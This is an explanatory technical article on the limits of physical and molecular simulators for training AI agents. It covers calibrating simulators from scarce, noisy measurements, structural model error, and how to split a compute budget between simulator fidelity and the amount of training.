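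Coarse-graining speeds up a simulation by merging several atoms into one bead. This leaves fewer particles to simulate and removes the fastest vibrations, which allows longer time steps. Learned coarse-grained models can sample a protein's shapes several orders of magnitude faster than all-atom simulations. They also remove the friction that the missing atoms provided, so Behler and colleagues warn that a model that produces shapes in the right proportions will generally be wrong about how fast the protein changes between them.

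### Generating shapes without simulating the path

Generative samplers skip the waiting altogether. A Boltzmann generator is a neural network that produces complete arrangements of atoms, each with a known probability q(x). In nature an arrangement x with energy U(x) has a probability proportional to e^(−U(x)/RT), so the program can correct the network's mistakes by giving each sample the weight

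$$w(x)\propto\frac{e^{-U(x)/RT}}{q(x)} .$$

The correction is exact in principle, but it wastes most samples for systems with many atoms. Suppose a small mismatch in each coordinate makes 1% of the samples useless. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the useful share is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one sample in 23,000. Behler and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand coordinates, or around a thousand atoms, which rules out most proteins in water.

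Emulators lack the exact correction used in Boltzmann generators. Microsoft Research trained an emulator called BioEmu on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion and on measured structures and stabilities. It reported in 2025 that BioEmu generates thousands of independent protein shapes per hour on a single graphics card. A conventional simulation might need to cover milliseconds of simulated time to produce the same variety. But users can't check an individual sample against an energy, as they can with a Boltzmann generator, and the emulator may repeat errors in its training simulations.

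Neither kind of sampler is a full simulator, because neither computes what follows an action. That is acceptable for an agent that proposes molecules and is rewarded according to the shapes they take. An agent that has to decide when to add a reagent or change the temperature also needs a simulation of how the system changes over time.

Learned integrators predict where the atoms will be after a much longer step than conventional simulators take. For steps beyond a few tens of femtoseconds, they have to draw the answer at random from a range of possible outcomes. With steps of one nanosecond, simulating a millisecond would take a million predictions. Errors can build up from one prediction to the next, as in video simulators, and researchers haven't yet shown that these models stay accurate over long runs or work for molecules unlike those in the training data.

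### From a protein to a cell or a furnace

A bacterium with a volume of one cubic micrometre contains about 10¹¹ atoms and takes at least 20 minutes to divide. Simulating one division atom by atom would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. At one microsecond per step, the simulation would take 19,000 years. Anton runs at close to that speed, but on systems with several million times fewer atoms.

The virtual cell that Hassabis describes would avoid this by representing chains of reactions instead of atoms. Such a model needs the rate of every reaction. Atomic simulations can supply only some of these rates, because an error of a few kcal/mol in an energy barrier makes the calculated rate wrong by a factor of hundreds. Laboratories would have to measure many of the other rates inside living cells, where crowding and location affect how fast reactions run.

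Making a new ceramic may mean heating a gram of mixed powders in a furnace for 12 hours. Simulating this atom by atom would involve about 10²² atoms and 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. The product depends on how the grains touch, which compound forms first, and whether an ingredient such as lithium evaporates. Calculated energies alone can suggest which product is most stable, but competing compounds often differ by only a few tens of meV per atom, and the better Matlantis potential has an average error of 80 meV per atom. Part of that error cancels between similar compounds, so the calculation is still useful for shortening a list of candidates.

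How adequate simulators are therefore depends on the task. Calculations of reaction energies for small main-group molecules are already accurate enough to replace some experiments. Potentials and samplers can give an agent useful early practice in choosing materials or protein designs, if someone checks the choices in a laboratory. No atomic simulator lets an agent practise running the furnace itself, which involves choosing the powders, the heating rate and when to stop.

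## Calibrating a simulator from few measurements

When a simulator gives wrong answers, developers can correct it with measurements of the real system. They rarely have many, because a robot trial takes an operator's time and measuring a melting point takes a sample and a furnace. A few measurements can remove much of the error when only the simulator's parameters are wrong, but they help much less with structural error, where the form of the equations is wrong.

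### Estimating mass and friction from a push

In system identification, engineers record how the real system moves and search for the parameter values θ with which the simulator best reproduces the recording,

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_t\big\|s^{\text{sim}}_t(\theta)-s^{\text{real}}_t\big\|^2 .$$

Suppose a robot pushes a block across a level table and the simulator needs the block's mass m and coefficient of friction μ. A push of force F accelerates the block at

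$$a=\frac{F}{m}-\mu g ,$$

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. If a push of 6 newtons produces an acceleration of 1.1, many pairs of values fit.

| Mass (kg) | Friction coefficient | Acceleration at 6 N | Acceleration at 12 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 8.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.19 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

Repeating the 6-newton push a thousand times measures the acceleration more precisely, but it can't show which row is right. Statisticians say this experiment does not identify the two parameters. Any of the three rows would work for a policy that only ever pushes with 6 newtons, but a policy that pushes harder needs the right one.

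A second push, of 12 newtons, separates the effect of mass from that of friction, because the difference between the two accelerations depends only on the mass. But the two forces must differ enough. If each acceleration is uncertain by 0.1 m/s², pushes of 6 and 12 newtons give the mass to within about 2%, while pushes of 6 and 6.1 newtons give almost no information about it. The robot could also measure friction by letting go of the moving block, which then slows at a rate of μg whatever its mass.

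Pushing an object can't determine its mass if the motor's force is an unknown multiple of the command, because doubling both the force and the mass leaves every movement unchanged. To identify a walking robot's motor without a torque sensor, Kovalev and colleagues had it swing a rod of known mass and inertia, which supplied the missing scale. They also made the motor's controller weaker than it is during walking so that the motor's friction would show more clearly in the recordings. Fitting three parameters cut the simulated motor's mean squared error on new commands to about an eighth. They had also tried a neural network that predicted the motor's torque, but its predictions varied widely where they had little data.

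### Measuring the system or randomizing the simulator

Developers who can't measure a parameter can randomize it instead. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a pendulum that a weak motor has to control. Their "real" pendulum was a second simulator with a hidden mass of 2 and length of 1.5, while the training simulator started with a guess of 1 for both. They ran between 0 and 50 trials on the "real" pendulum, applying random torques and reading its speed through a noisy sensor. They estimated mass and length from these trials, then trained a policy either at the estimates or across a range of values around them.

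| Trials on the hidden pendulum | Average score when trained at the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −771 |
| 5 | −420 |
| 10 | −344 |
| 50 | −337 |

Ten trials gave nearly all of the improvement. When any measurements were available, randomizing around the estimate made the policy worse, and the widest band, 50% either side of the estimate, lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. A policy trained across the whole plausible range, without any measurements, scored −749, although that range included the true values. It had to handle every pendulum in the range and was mediocre on each. The policy apparently had no memory, and one with memory might have done better.

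The estimates themselves remained poor. After 50 trials, the distance between the estimated and true values had fallen only from 1.12 to 0.64, partly because sensor noise biased the fit. The remaining error may not matter for this task, or it may be one reason even the best policy fell short of ideal control. The estimates stopped improving after about five trials with half the noise, but needed closer to 50 with double the noise.

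The experiment tests how much randomization is still worthwhile after a given amount of measurement. It doesn't really divide a budget between the two, because randomization uses no real trials. Almost no randomization was worthwhile, but this was a very favourable case, with correct equations and two unknown parameters. The theory of domain randomization also relies on the assumption that some choice of parameters reproduces the real system, which *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) calls realizability. Rizvi and Tomar say that the ordering may change when this assumption is false.

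### When the equations are wrong

In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard way of describing a simulator that is wrong even with its best parameters,

$$y(x)=\eta(x,\theta)+\delta(x)+\varepsilon .$$

A measurement y under conditions x equals the simulator's output η, plus a discrepancy δ that depends on x, plus random measurement noise ε. The discrepancy represents the simulator's structural error, and most system identification implicitly assumes it is zero by leaving it out.

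The sliding block shows how calibration can go wrong when a simulator leaves out a force. Suppose the table is oily, so that drag proportional to the block's speed v slows it in addition to ordinary friction. When the robot lets go, the block decelerates at μg + v, with a true μ of 0.30. The simulator has no drag, so an engineer who measures a deceleration of 3.94 m/s² at about 1 m/s concludes that μ is 0.40. If each measurement is uncertain by 0.5 m/s², ten of them give μ to within about 0.016, and 10,000 to within 0.0005. The extra measurements make the engineer much more confident in the same wrong value, which is now about 200 standard errors from the true one. At 3 m/s the calibrated simulator still predicts 3.94 m/s², but the real block decelerates at 5.94 m/s².

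In general, the squared error of the estimate is about

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

where σ²/n is the part due to noise, which shrinks with the number of measurements n, and b is the bias from the missing physics, which doesn't. The usual error bar includes only the noise.

Adding δ to the model removes the false confidence but doesn't recover the friction. A μ of 0.30 with a discrepancy of v fits the measurements at every speed, and so does a μ of 0.40 with a discrepancy of about v − 1. Kennedy and O'Hagan described δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, which allows both answers. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the analyst's initial assumptions about the discrepancy can therefore keep influencing the estimated parameters however much data is collected. *Bayesian Model Calibration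 for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites work by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, who found that only knowing the form of the discrepancy beforehand reduced the bias. For the block, it is enough to know that there is no drag at zero speed. The discrepancy must then be zero there, which rules out a μ of 0.40.

Other kinds of measurement can supply some of this knowledge. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends varying the operating conditions, for example by dragging the block very slowly as well as quickly. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) cites evidence that fitting several measured quantities together also helps.

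Whether the true friction matters depends on the simulator's purpose. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, note that the method predicts the real system's response more reliably than it estimates the parameters. An agent that practises sliding blocks at speeds the engineer has measured needs only the prediction. Beyond those speeds, the discrepancy predicted by a Gaussian process with the usual settings returns towards zero. At 5 metres per second, the corrected simulator would predict a slowing of 3 or 4, while the real figure is about 8.

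*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a meaning in the underlying science, from tuning parameters, which have none. Calibration can turn a physical parameter into a tuning parameter without anyone noticing. The μ of 0.40 started as a physical quantity but now also includes the effect of the oil. That can be acceptable in a simulator built for one task. But a simulator for general agents may use the same number when a hand grips the block. There is no sliding speed in that case, so the grip would be weaker than the simulator predicts.

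### Learning a correction while the robot drives

Robotics researchers often train a neural network to supply the discrepancy. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, write the robot's next state as

$$s_{t+1}=f_\psi(s_t,a_t)+g_\phi(s_t,a_t)+\varepsilon ,$$

where f is a physics engine with parameters ψ and g is a residual correction, which covers what the engine gets wrong with those parameters. They tested the method on a small four-wheeled robot with a broken front axle. The program estimates 13 physical parameters, such as the friction of each wheel, together with a correction to the robot's motion and another to its map of the terrain. It does this from two seconds of driving, then fine-tunes the policy in the corrected simulator while the robot continues.

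On snow, the program set the damping of the broken wheel to about zero, as expected for a wheel that spins freely. The robot then drove figures of eight on snow, mud and wet grass. With fine-tuning on the real driving data alone, it completed 7 of 27 laps (26%). Calibrating only the physical parameters raised this to 14 (52%), and adding the residual corrections raised it to 19 (70%). With so few laps, the benefit of the residual corrections could be chance, but simulated tests support it. Removing the corrections lowered the score in all ten combinations of robot and terrain, although the loss was only 0.03 for the humanoid and 0.34 for the four-legged robot, on a scale where the full method typically scores below 1.

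Two seconds of data alone can't determine a terrain map with more than 16,000 points. The program can still produce one because it was trained on a million simulated stretches of driving for which the researchers knew the right answer, and so learned which corrections are plausible. Its developers chose which kinds of error to include in those simulations. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan describe the same trade-off, in which strong assumptions make up for scarce data. Yu and Liu also couldn't check the corrections directly on the real robot, so they judged them by how well it drove.

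### Errors that experiments can repair

A simulator calibrated on past operations can be wrong even if its equations are adequate, because of how the data were collected. *Mind the Sim-to-Real Gap & Think Like a Scientist* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper with the sold-out shop, gives the example of vans that offer HIV tests. Suppose a van finds ten new cases a week in a neighbourhood when infections are high and two when they are low, and each is equally common. If the organisers sent vans only when they had heard that infections were high, their records would average ten cases a week, but vans sent at random would find six on average. A simulator fitted to the records would overestimate the benefit by four cases a week, and more records of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error.

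Parikh and colleagues call this part of the error the shift between calibration and deployment, ε^h. It also covers changes in the world since the data were collected. The rest is misspecification, ε^m, which arises when the simulator can't represent the true relationship. They put both into the simulation lemma,

$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}|\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\epsilon^h_r+\epsilon^m_r\big)+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big(\epsilon^h_p+\epsilon^m_p\big),$$

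where r marks errors in the reward, p errors in the next state, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. Randomized trials reduce the shift, because a van sent by coin toss arrives in good weeks and bad ones alike. The remaining error from those trials falls with the square root of their number. Misspecification stays the same however many trials the planner runs. Before paying for experiments, a planner should therefore ask which kind of error dominates, and a simulator with a very large error may be a poor candidate for more trials.

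The claim that nothing reduces misspecification holds only while the planner keeps the same kind of simulator. Adding a residual correction or a drag term changes what the simulator can represent, so new data can reduce the error. As defined, ε^m also includes noise from a limited calibration set, which more data would reduce. In practice, the split is most useful as a warning that refitting the same equations can reduce the error only so far.

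The paper also divides the improvements a planner could make into local and reachability gaps. A local gap comes from choosing the wrong action in situations the policy already encounters, and ordinary operation closes it over time. A reachability gap lies in situations the policy never enters. Parikh and colleagues construct a chain of states where the simulator's only error is to underestimate the reward at the last state. As with the sold-out shop, the policy never reaches the state that would provide the evidence to correct the error, so someone has to send it there deliberately.

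### Calibrating molecular simulators against experiment

Interatomic potentials inherit the errors of the DFT functional they imitate. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, use experiments to estimate these errors. Their method, PET-UAFD, starts with five potentials, each trained to imitate a different version of DFT (PBE, PBEsol, PBE+U, r²SCAN, and r²SCAN with a correction for dispersion). It mixes their predictions,

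$$V(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}w_i V_i(A),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1 ,$$

for an arrangement of atoms A. The weights must add up to one, so four of them are free.

A single best set of weights would give a prediction without an error bar. Kellner and colleagues instead fit a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, with a mean w₀ and a spread. Where the five potentials agree, every plausible mixture gives the same answer and the predicted uncertainty is small. The fit minimizes

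$$\sum_n\frac{(t_n-\bar y_n)^2}{\sigma_n^2}+\sum_n\log\sigma_n^2 ,$$

where t is the experimental value, ȳ the average prediction and σ its predicted uncertainty. The first sum penalizes errors larger than the method expected, and the second penalizes it for always expecting large ones. The mean has four free numbers and the spread another ten, so the experiments have to determine only 14.

The calibration data consist of the energies needed to break 222 molecules into atoms, and three properties of 44 solids: the energy that holds the crystal together, the spacing of its atoms and its resistance to compression. That makes 354 values before the removal of outliers. The best mixture was almost entirely the dispersion-corrected r²SCAN potential, with a weight of 1.01. The mixture's typical error for the molecules was 0.29 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.33 for that potential alone.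 An error of 0.29 electronvolts is nearly 7 kcal/mol, far from chemical accuracy, and much of it comes from how the networks handle isolated atoms. The calibration therefore did little to improve the predictions and mainly provided error bars.

To test the error bars, the researchers simulated 21 liquids, mostly molten metals but also water and molten salt. None of the calibration data described a liquid. The predicted densities were off by an average of 0.30 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with 0.30 for the best single potential and 0.41 for the PBE potential. These averages leave out arsenic, for which three of the five potentials failed. More importantly, the predicted uncertainties were small for liquids such as sodium and large for those such as manganese and chromium, where the simulated structures were least accurate. One of the alternative mixtures had an average error of only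 0.26, but Kellner and colleagues do not recommend it, because they could have picked it only by using the test results.

The comparison also showed what DFT gets wrong about liquid gallium. The liquid's atoms form two kinds of local arrangement, and the potentials disagree mainly about the proportions of the two. Knowing the source of the disagreement is more useful to a chemist than having an error bar that gives only its size.

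Running the method in full takes about 25 times as much computing as an ordinary simulation, because it needs five simulations and each has to evaluate all five potentials. A faster version, PET-EXP, uses one network with five sets of output layers and runs a single simulation with the best mixture, V₀. It then estimates what another mixture, V_α, would have given for a property z,

$$\langle z\rangle_\alpha\approx\langle z\rangle_0-\frac{1}{k_BT}\Big[\langle z\,(V_\alpha-V_0)\rangle_0-\langle z\rangle_0\langle V_\alpha-V_0\rangle_0\Big],$$

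where the angle brackets are averages over the simulation. If the denser snapshots have a higher energy under V_α than under V₀, the liquid would visit them less often under V_α, so the formula lowers the predicted density. For liquid gallium, this shortcut gave almost the same uncertainties as the full method at hardly more than the cost of a normal run.

The error bars measure disagreement between five potentials, so they miss any error that all five share. During calibration, the researchers removed carbon, vanadium, calcium and the lithium molecule Li₂ because the potentials agreed too closely for the size of their error. They also removed potassium, rubidium, strontium, caesium and barium, whose atoms sit too far apart for networks that only use information from within 4.5 ångströms (0.45 nanometres) of each atom. Removing such cases is reasonable for a stable fit, and the paper lists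 them all, but someone who simulates a new material doesn't know whether it should be excluded too. Even among the remaining solids, errors in binding energy were about twice as large as predicted where the predicted errors were smallest. Adding functionals from other families would help, since they are less likely to share the same errors.

### Fitting structures to partial observations

Many experiments on molecules don't directly measure what a simulator computes. An instrument may record a blurred image of a protein, or the distance between two points on it, while the simulator produces the positions of thousands of atoms. In *Bridging the Simulation-to-Experiment Gap with Generative Models using Adversarial Distribution Alignment* (2026), Nelson, Kreiman and colleagues train a generative model on simulated structures. They then change the model as little as possible to make its structures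 give the same distribution of observations as the experiment.

If there is only one kind of observation, o, the solution has a simple form,

$$\mu^*(x)=\mu_{\text{sim}}(x)\,\frac{\nu(o(x))}{\mu_{\text{sim}}(o(x))},$$

where μ_sim(x) is the simulator's probability for structure x, and ν and μ_sim(o) are the measured and simulated probabilities of the observation. Take a protein that the simulator shows closed 80% of the time and open 20% of the time, while experiments find it equally often in both states. The method multiplies the probability of every closed structure by 0.625 and of every open one by 2.5.

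When there are several kinds of observation, experiments usually show how each varies separately but not how they vary together, so the formula no longer applies. Nelson and colleagues then train a second network for each kind of observation to tell generated values from measured ones, and adjust the generative model until these networks can't tell them apart. This compares whole distributions, whereas older methods often match only averages. A protein that is always 2 nanometres wide has the same average width as one that spends equal time at 1 and 3, but a drug might bind to only one of them. They prove that the generated observations approach the measured ones as the experiments get more weight. In tests on synthetic data, small molecules and experimental protein data, the match improved as they added more kinds of observation.

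Even a perfect match to the measurements would leave much of the structure undetermined. Suppose 90% of the open proteins are twisted in the simulator, but only 10% are in reality. If the experiment measures only whether a protein is open, 90% of the open proteins will still be twisted in the corrected model. The method also can't produce a structure that has zero probability in the simulator. It is a good way to correct the proportions of shapes that the simulator already produces, but the relative proportions of shapes that the instrument can't distinguish still depend on the simulator's physics.

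### Scarce and noisy measurements

These methods depend on experimental data, which are much scarcer than calculations. Matbench, a 2020 set of benchmark problems for materials, contains 106,113 calculated band gaps and 4,604 measured ones. Drug discovery has more measurements. By 2024 BindingDB, a public database, held about 2.9 million measurements of how strongly 1.3 million compounds bind to proteins, or just over two per compound. For many of these measurements, nobody has determined how the compound sits in the protein. PDBbind, which pairs binding strengths with measured structures, contained about 19,000 such pairs in its 2020 version.

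Laboratories also report different binding constants for the same compound and protein. In 2012, Kramer and colleagues compared such repeated measurements and estimated that a published binding constant has a typical error of 0.54 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. This is a factor of 3.5 in binding strength, or about 0.7 kcal/mol, which is most of the 1 kcal/mol margin that chemists call chemical accuracy. Differences in temperature, acidity and protein preparation all contribute.

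Journals publish few failed experiments, and collecting more published data doesn't correct this bias. If a type of reaction works 20% of the time, and chemists report every success but only one failure in ten, the published success rate will be 71%. An agent trained in a simulator calibrated on these reports would learn to expect most attempts to work.

Noise slows calibration because halving an error bar takes four times as many measurements, and even that holds only when the errors are independent. If a laboratory's thermometer reads five degrees high, repeating the measurement with it won't reveal the error. The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation can't distinguish such an error from a discrepancy between the simulator and reality, so the correction to the simulator includes the thermometer's error. Measurements from a second laboratory can expose the disagreement, but they can't by themselves show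 which thermometer is right.

Noise also makes it difficult to tell whether calibration has worked. If a model's own error is σ_model and the measurement error is σ_lab, the error seen in a test is about

$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2+\sigma_{\text{lab}}^2}.$$

If laboratory measurements have an error of 0.74 kcal/mol, a perfect model of binding would appear to be off by 0.74, and a model with a real error of 0.5 would appear to be off by 0.89. In a test on 20 compounds, chance shifts each figure by 0.12 to 0.14, so the perfect model could easily score worse than the other. A test on a few hundred compounds would usually tell the two apart. A developer who keeps adjusting the simulator until its apparent error falls well below 0.74 is fitting it to noise in the measurements.

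The same difficulty arises with the liquids in the PET-UAFD test. The method was overconfident about the structure of molten salt, scandium and vanadium. Kellner and colleagues suspect that the reference measurements are inaccurate, which is plausible because earlier papers had questioned them, but the test can't show whether the error bars were right in these cases. The calibration doesn't yet allow for experimental error.

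### When a few measurements are enough

Supporters of simulation can answer, with good evidence, that which measurements are taken matters more than how many. Two different pushes gave more information about the block than a thousand identical ones. Ten trials were enough for the pendulum, even with random torques, which Rizvi and Tomar note are less informative than planned ones. PET-UAFD used a few hundred properties of molecules and solids to produce useful error bars for liquids.

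A planner can also calculate which measurements to make. Parikh and colleagues propose choosing the trials that most reduce the uncertainty in a policy's score. In the simplest case, an unknown reward r contributes

$$\frac{(\partial V/\partial r)^2}{1/\sigma_0^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

to that uncertainty, where σ₀ is the initial uncertainty about r, n is the number of trials and σ² is the variance of one trial. The numerator measures how strongly the policy's score V depends on r. If one unknown affects the score 20 times as strongly as another and both are equally uncertain, it contributes 400 times as much and should get the first trials. *Sim2Act* (2026) applies a related idea to data that developers already have. An adversarial program gives more weight to simulator errors that would change which action looks best, so training corrects those first.

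All of these successes depend on knowing what the unknowns are, because the formula ranks only quantities that appear in the simulator. If the simulator has no term for oil on the table, calculations with it will never lead to an experiment that measures drag. A careful engineer might still find the drag by testing at some speeds just because nobody had tried them. A well-chosen set of measurements therefore includes some that the simulator gives no reason to make, and it is hard to limit their number.

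New objects are also a problem, because a measurement of one object may not apply to the next. Ten pushes can calibrate one block, but a household robot handles thousands of things. Measurements carry over when the objects are similar. For example, if 20 cotton shirts have friction coefficients between 0.35 and 0.45, the next one will probably fall in or near that range, and randomization can cover the remaining uncertainty. A silk shirt may fall far outside it. World Labs' hope of reusing recordings across thousands of variations is therefore reasonable for similar objects, but a new material still needs the separate tuning that *VIRAL* describes.

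Chemistry has an advantage here, since all materials are made from the same hundred or so elements and obey the same equation. A DFT error in one oxide will often recur in similar oxides, so measuring a few can help correct the rest. But a new catalyst may be useful because of an electronic structure that none of the calibrated materials has, and agents that search for unusual materials will tend to choose such catalysts. Developers should therefore test a calibrated simulator on whole families of materials or objects that they left out of the calibration. Testing it on random measurements held back from the same families would overstate its accuracy on new ones.

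In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on their laboratory's notebooks, including unpublished failures, and used it to choose conditions for making crystals from organic ingredients they had not tried. The model's choices worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own. This suggests that this kind of transfer can extend to new ingredients, at least when the type of reaction is the same as in the notebooks. Automated laboratories could record such failures routinely.

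## Finer simulation or more practice on a fixed computing budget

Calibration can make a simulator more accurate without making it slower. Finer simulation usually makes every step take longer, and training needs an enormous number of steps. The computing it takes is roughly

$$\text{cost}=\text{episodes}\times\text{steps per episode}\times\text{cost per step}.$$

A simulator that takes all night to model one car crash may be fast enough for an engineer, but it is too slow for reinforcement learning. Training Choi and colleagues' humanoid took about 369 million simulation steps. Running that many steps takes three minutes at two million steps a second, but almost 12 years at one second a step. Splitting the slower run across 1,000 machines would shorten it to four days but use the same total amount of computing.

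The simulator may also run many physics steps for each step of the policy. Soft objects need substantially more of these substeps than rigid ones to keep the calculation stable, according to *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

### Dividing a budget between detail and practice

Suppose a developer estimates a policy's average score from n simulated runs, in a simulator that divides space into a grid with spacing h. The coarseness of the grid shifts the average by an amount proportional to h^q, called the bias. Chance differences between runs add a sampling error proportional to 1/√n. If one run costs h^(−p), the whole budget is C = nh^(−p), and the squared error is

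$$A^2h^{2q}+\frac{B^2}{n}=A^2h^{2q}+\frac{B^2h^{-p}}{C},$$

where A and B are constants. A finer grid reduces the first term but leaves computing for fewer runs, which increases the second. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives the best spacing, h ∝ C^(−1/(2q+p)), and with it

$$\text{error}\propto C^{-q/(2q+p)}.$$

For a liquid or a soft body in three dimensions, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires halving the time step too, so p = 4. With q = 1, the error falls only as the sixth root of the computing budget. Halving the error takes a grid twice as fine, which needs 16 times the computing per run, and four times as many runs, for 64 times the computing in total. If only the sampling error mattered, four times the computing would be enough.

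The formula is standard for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate averages from random runs. *Advanced Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods* (2017) gives the computing required as proportional to error^(−2−p/q). *Multilevel Monte Carlo for stochastic differential equations with small noise* (2014) works out a milder case, p = q = 1, in which halving the error takes eight times as much computing.

The table shows the effect of using 16 times as much computing when p = 4 and q = 1, starting from the best split of the original budget. The units are arbitrary.

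| Use of the extra computing | Bias | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original budget) | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 16 times as many runs | 1.41 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| Grid twice as fine | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Best split | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.09 |

This is only an illustration and does not hold for all robot training. A rigid-body engine has no spatial grid to refine, so its p is closer to 1. A better numerical method with q = 2 would cut the factor of 64 to 16. A finer grid does not reduce structural error. A bias that raises every policy's score equally does not harm training.

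Training can also fail more abruptly than the square-root rule suggests. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk on rough ground with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The usual setup collects data from 4,096 parallel copies before each policy update. With 32 copies or fewer, the average score fell to nearly zero, even though the policy had already practised in a simpler simulator. A very accurate simulator may therefore fail to train a policy if it supplies too little data per update.

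### Measured speeds of robot simulators

Soft materials can slow a simulator by a factor of hundreds. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, reports 2.03 million steps per second on one RTX 4090 graphics card for balancing a pole on a cart. Pushing a soft body ran at 8,860 steps per second, about 230 times slower. Running more copies in parallel kept speeding up the pole task until there were 8,192, but the soft-body task gained little beyond about 512. In most of the heavier tasks, including those with fluids and tissue, simulation took up nearly all of the training time, so speeding up the learning computation would have saved little.

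Simulating contacts between rigid objects also takes a lot of computing. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ran seven simulators on a smaller card, an RTX 5070, each with as many parallel copies as it could handle. In one scene, a robot arm moved randomly, and in the other, a stack of 27 cubes fell to the ground. The study also rolled a steel ball into a real stack of cubes 16 times and compared the cubes' final positions with the simulators' predictions.

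| Simulator | Robot arm, steps per second | Falling cubes, steps per second | Average distance from real cube positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,300 | 4.8 cm |
| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 4.2 cm |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,300 | 4.0 cm |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 472,000 | 5.4 cm |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,800 | 2.5 cm |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.4 cm |
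| Madrona | Not supported | 481,000 | 212 cm |

Madrona simulated the cubes fastest but was by far the least accurate, because its cubes had too little friction and kept sliding. The other results don't show a simple trade-off between speed and accuracy. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill both use PhysX, but one was twice as far from reality as the other, so the settings probably matter as much as the engine. MJX and Genesis produced the same outcome in every copy, so they can't reproduce the spread of the real trials. Their distances from reality would be above zero even if that outcome were typical of those trials.

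Running copies of a simulation in parallel can make results harder to repeat. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order in each copy, which changes the rounding, and collisions magnify the difference. In Isaac Lab, the cubes in copies that started identically ended up about four centimetres apart on average.

*Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* (Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues) rates MuJoCo's physical accuracy as high and that of MJX, its version for graphics cards, as medium. It also rates Chrono's accuracy as high, and Chrono can use graphics cards, so running on graphics cards doesn't by itself make an engine inaccurate.

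When a policy needs camera images, rendering them usually takes more computing than simulating the physics. *Isaac Lab* (2025) reports 1.6 million steps per second on eight graphics cards when training a simulated arm to open a drawer, with the policy receiving joint angles and positions directly instead of images. On a single card, Isaac Lab's most realistic camera ran out of memory beyond 48 copies of the simulation, while simpler cameras allowed several thousand.

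Graphics memory also limits how many copies of a soft-tissue simulator can run at once. The test machine in *FF-SRL* (2025) could run 80 copies of the simulator, but only 32 during training, because the learning program needed graphics memory too.

### A claim of 43 million steps per second

When researchers released Genesis in 2024, The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported that the simulator ran simple simulations at up to 43 million frames per second. Each frame covers a hundredth of a second, which gives the reported speed of 430,000 times real time.

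The Genesis developers had tested three scenes for the release, but the advertised speed came from only one, a robot arm in a static setting, simulated on an RTX 4090. When an arm holds still and touches nothing, the contact solver has almost nothing to compute. After a critic claimed that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised, the developers published further tests with moving arms and grasped objects.

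Zhang and colleagues tested Genesis on a smaller graphics card than the one used for the advertised speed. It ran at about a quarter of that speed with a moving arm, which is still very fast, but at about 1/1,900 of it with 27 falling cubes. Comparisons with other engines also depend on the scene. *A Survey* (2025) cites public benchmarks in which Genesis was 2.7 to 11.8 times as fast as Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Genesis was six times as fast as Isaac Lab, Isaac Gym's successor, with the arm, but 21 times slower with the cubes.

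"Faster than reality" also refers to the combined speed of all the copies. In the arm test, 131,072 copies shared 11.1 million steps per second, so each arm took about 85 steps, or 0.85 simulated seconds, per real second. At that rate, a thousand short grasps run in parallel finish very quickly. But one hour-long episode of tidying a kitchen would take more than an hour, unless the developer ran fewer copies, each at a higher speed.

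### Rewards per day from molecular simulators

The same trade-off is much steeper for molecules. Suppose a cluster has 100 machines, each running one calculation at a time, and a step takes 0.2 milliseconds with a classical force field, 5 milliseconds with a machine-learning interatomic potential and one minute with DFT. These are illustrative round figures for a small system. An agent's reward might depend on the energy of one fixed arrangement of atoms, which takes a single calculation, or on the density of a liquid, which takes perhaps a million steps, or one simulated nanosecond.

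| Method | Energy rewards per day | Density rewards per day | Time for a million density rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force field | 43 billion | 43,200 | 23 days |
| Interatomic potential | 1.7 billion | 1,730 | 1.6 years |
| DFT | 144,000 | One a week, on average | 19,000 years |

DFT is therefore fast enough to train an agent that proposes molecules and needs only their energies, since a million such rewards take a week. It is far too slow for the density task. Rewards would average one a week, but the agent would receive none for the first 1.9 years because every run takes that long.

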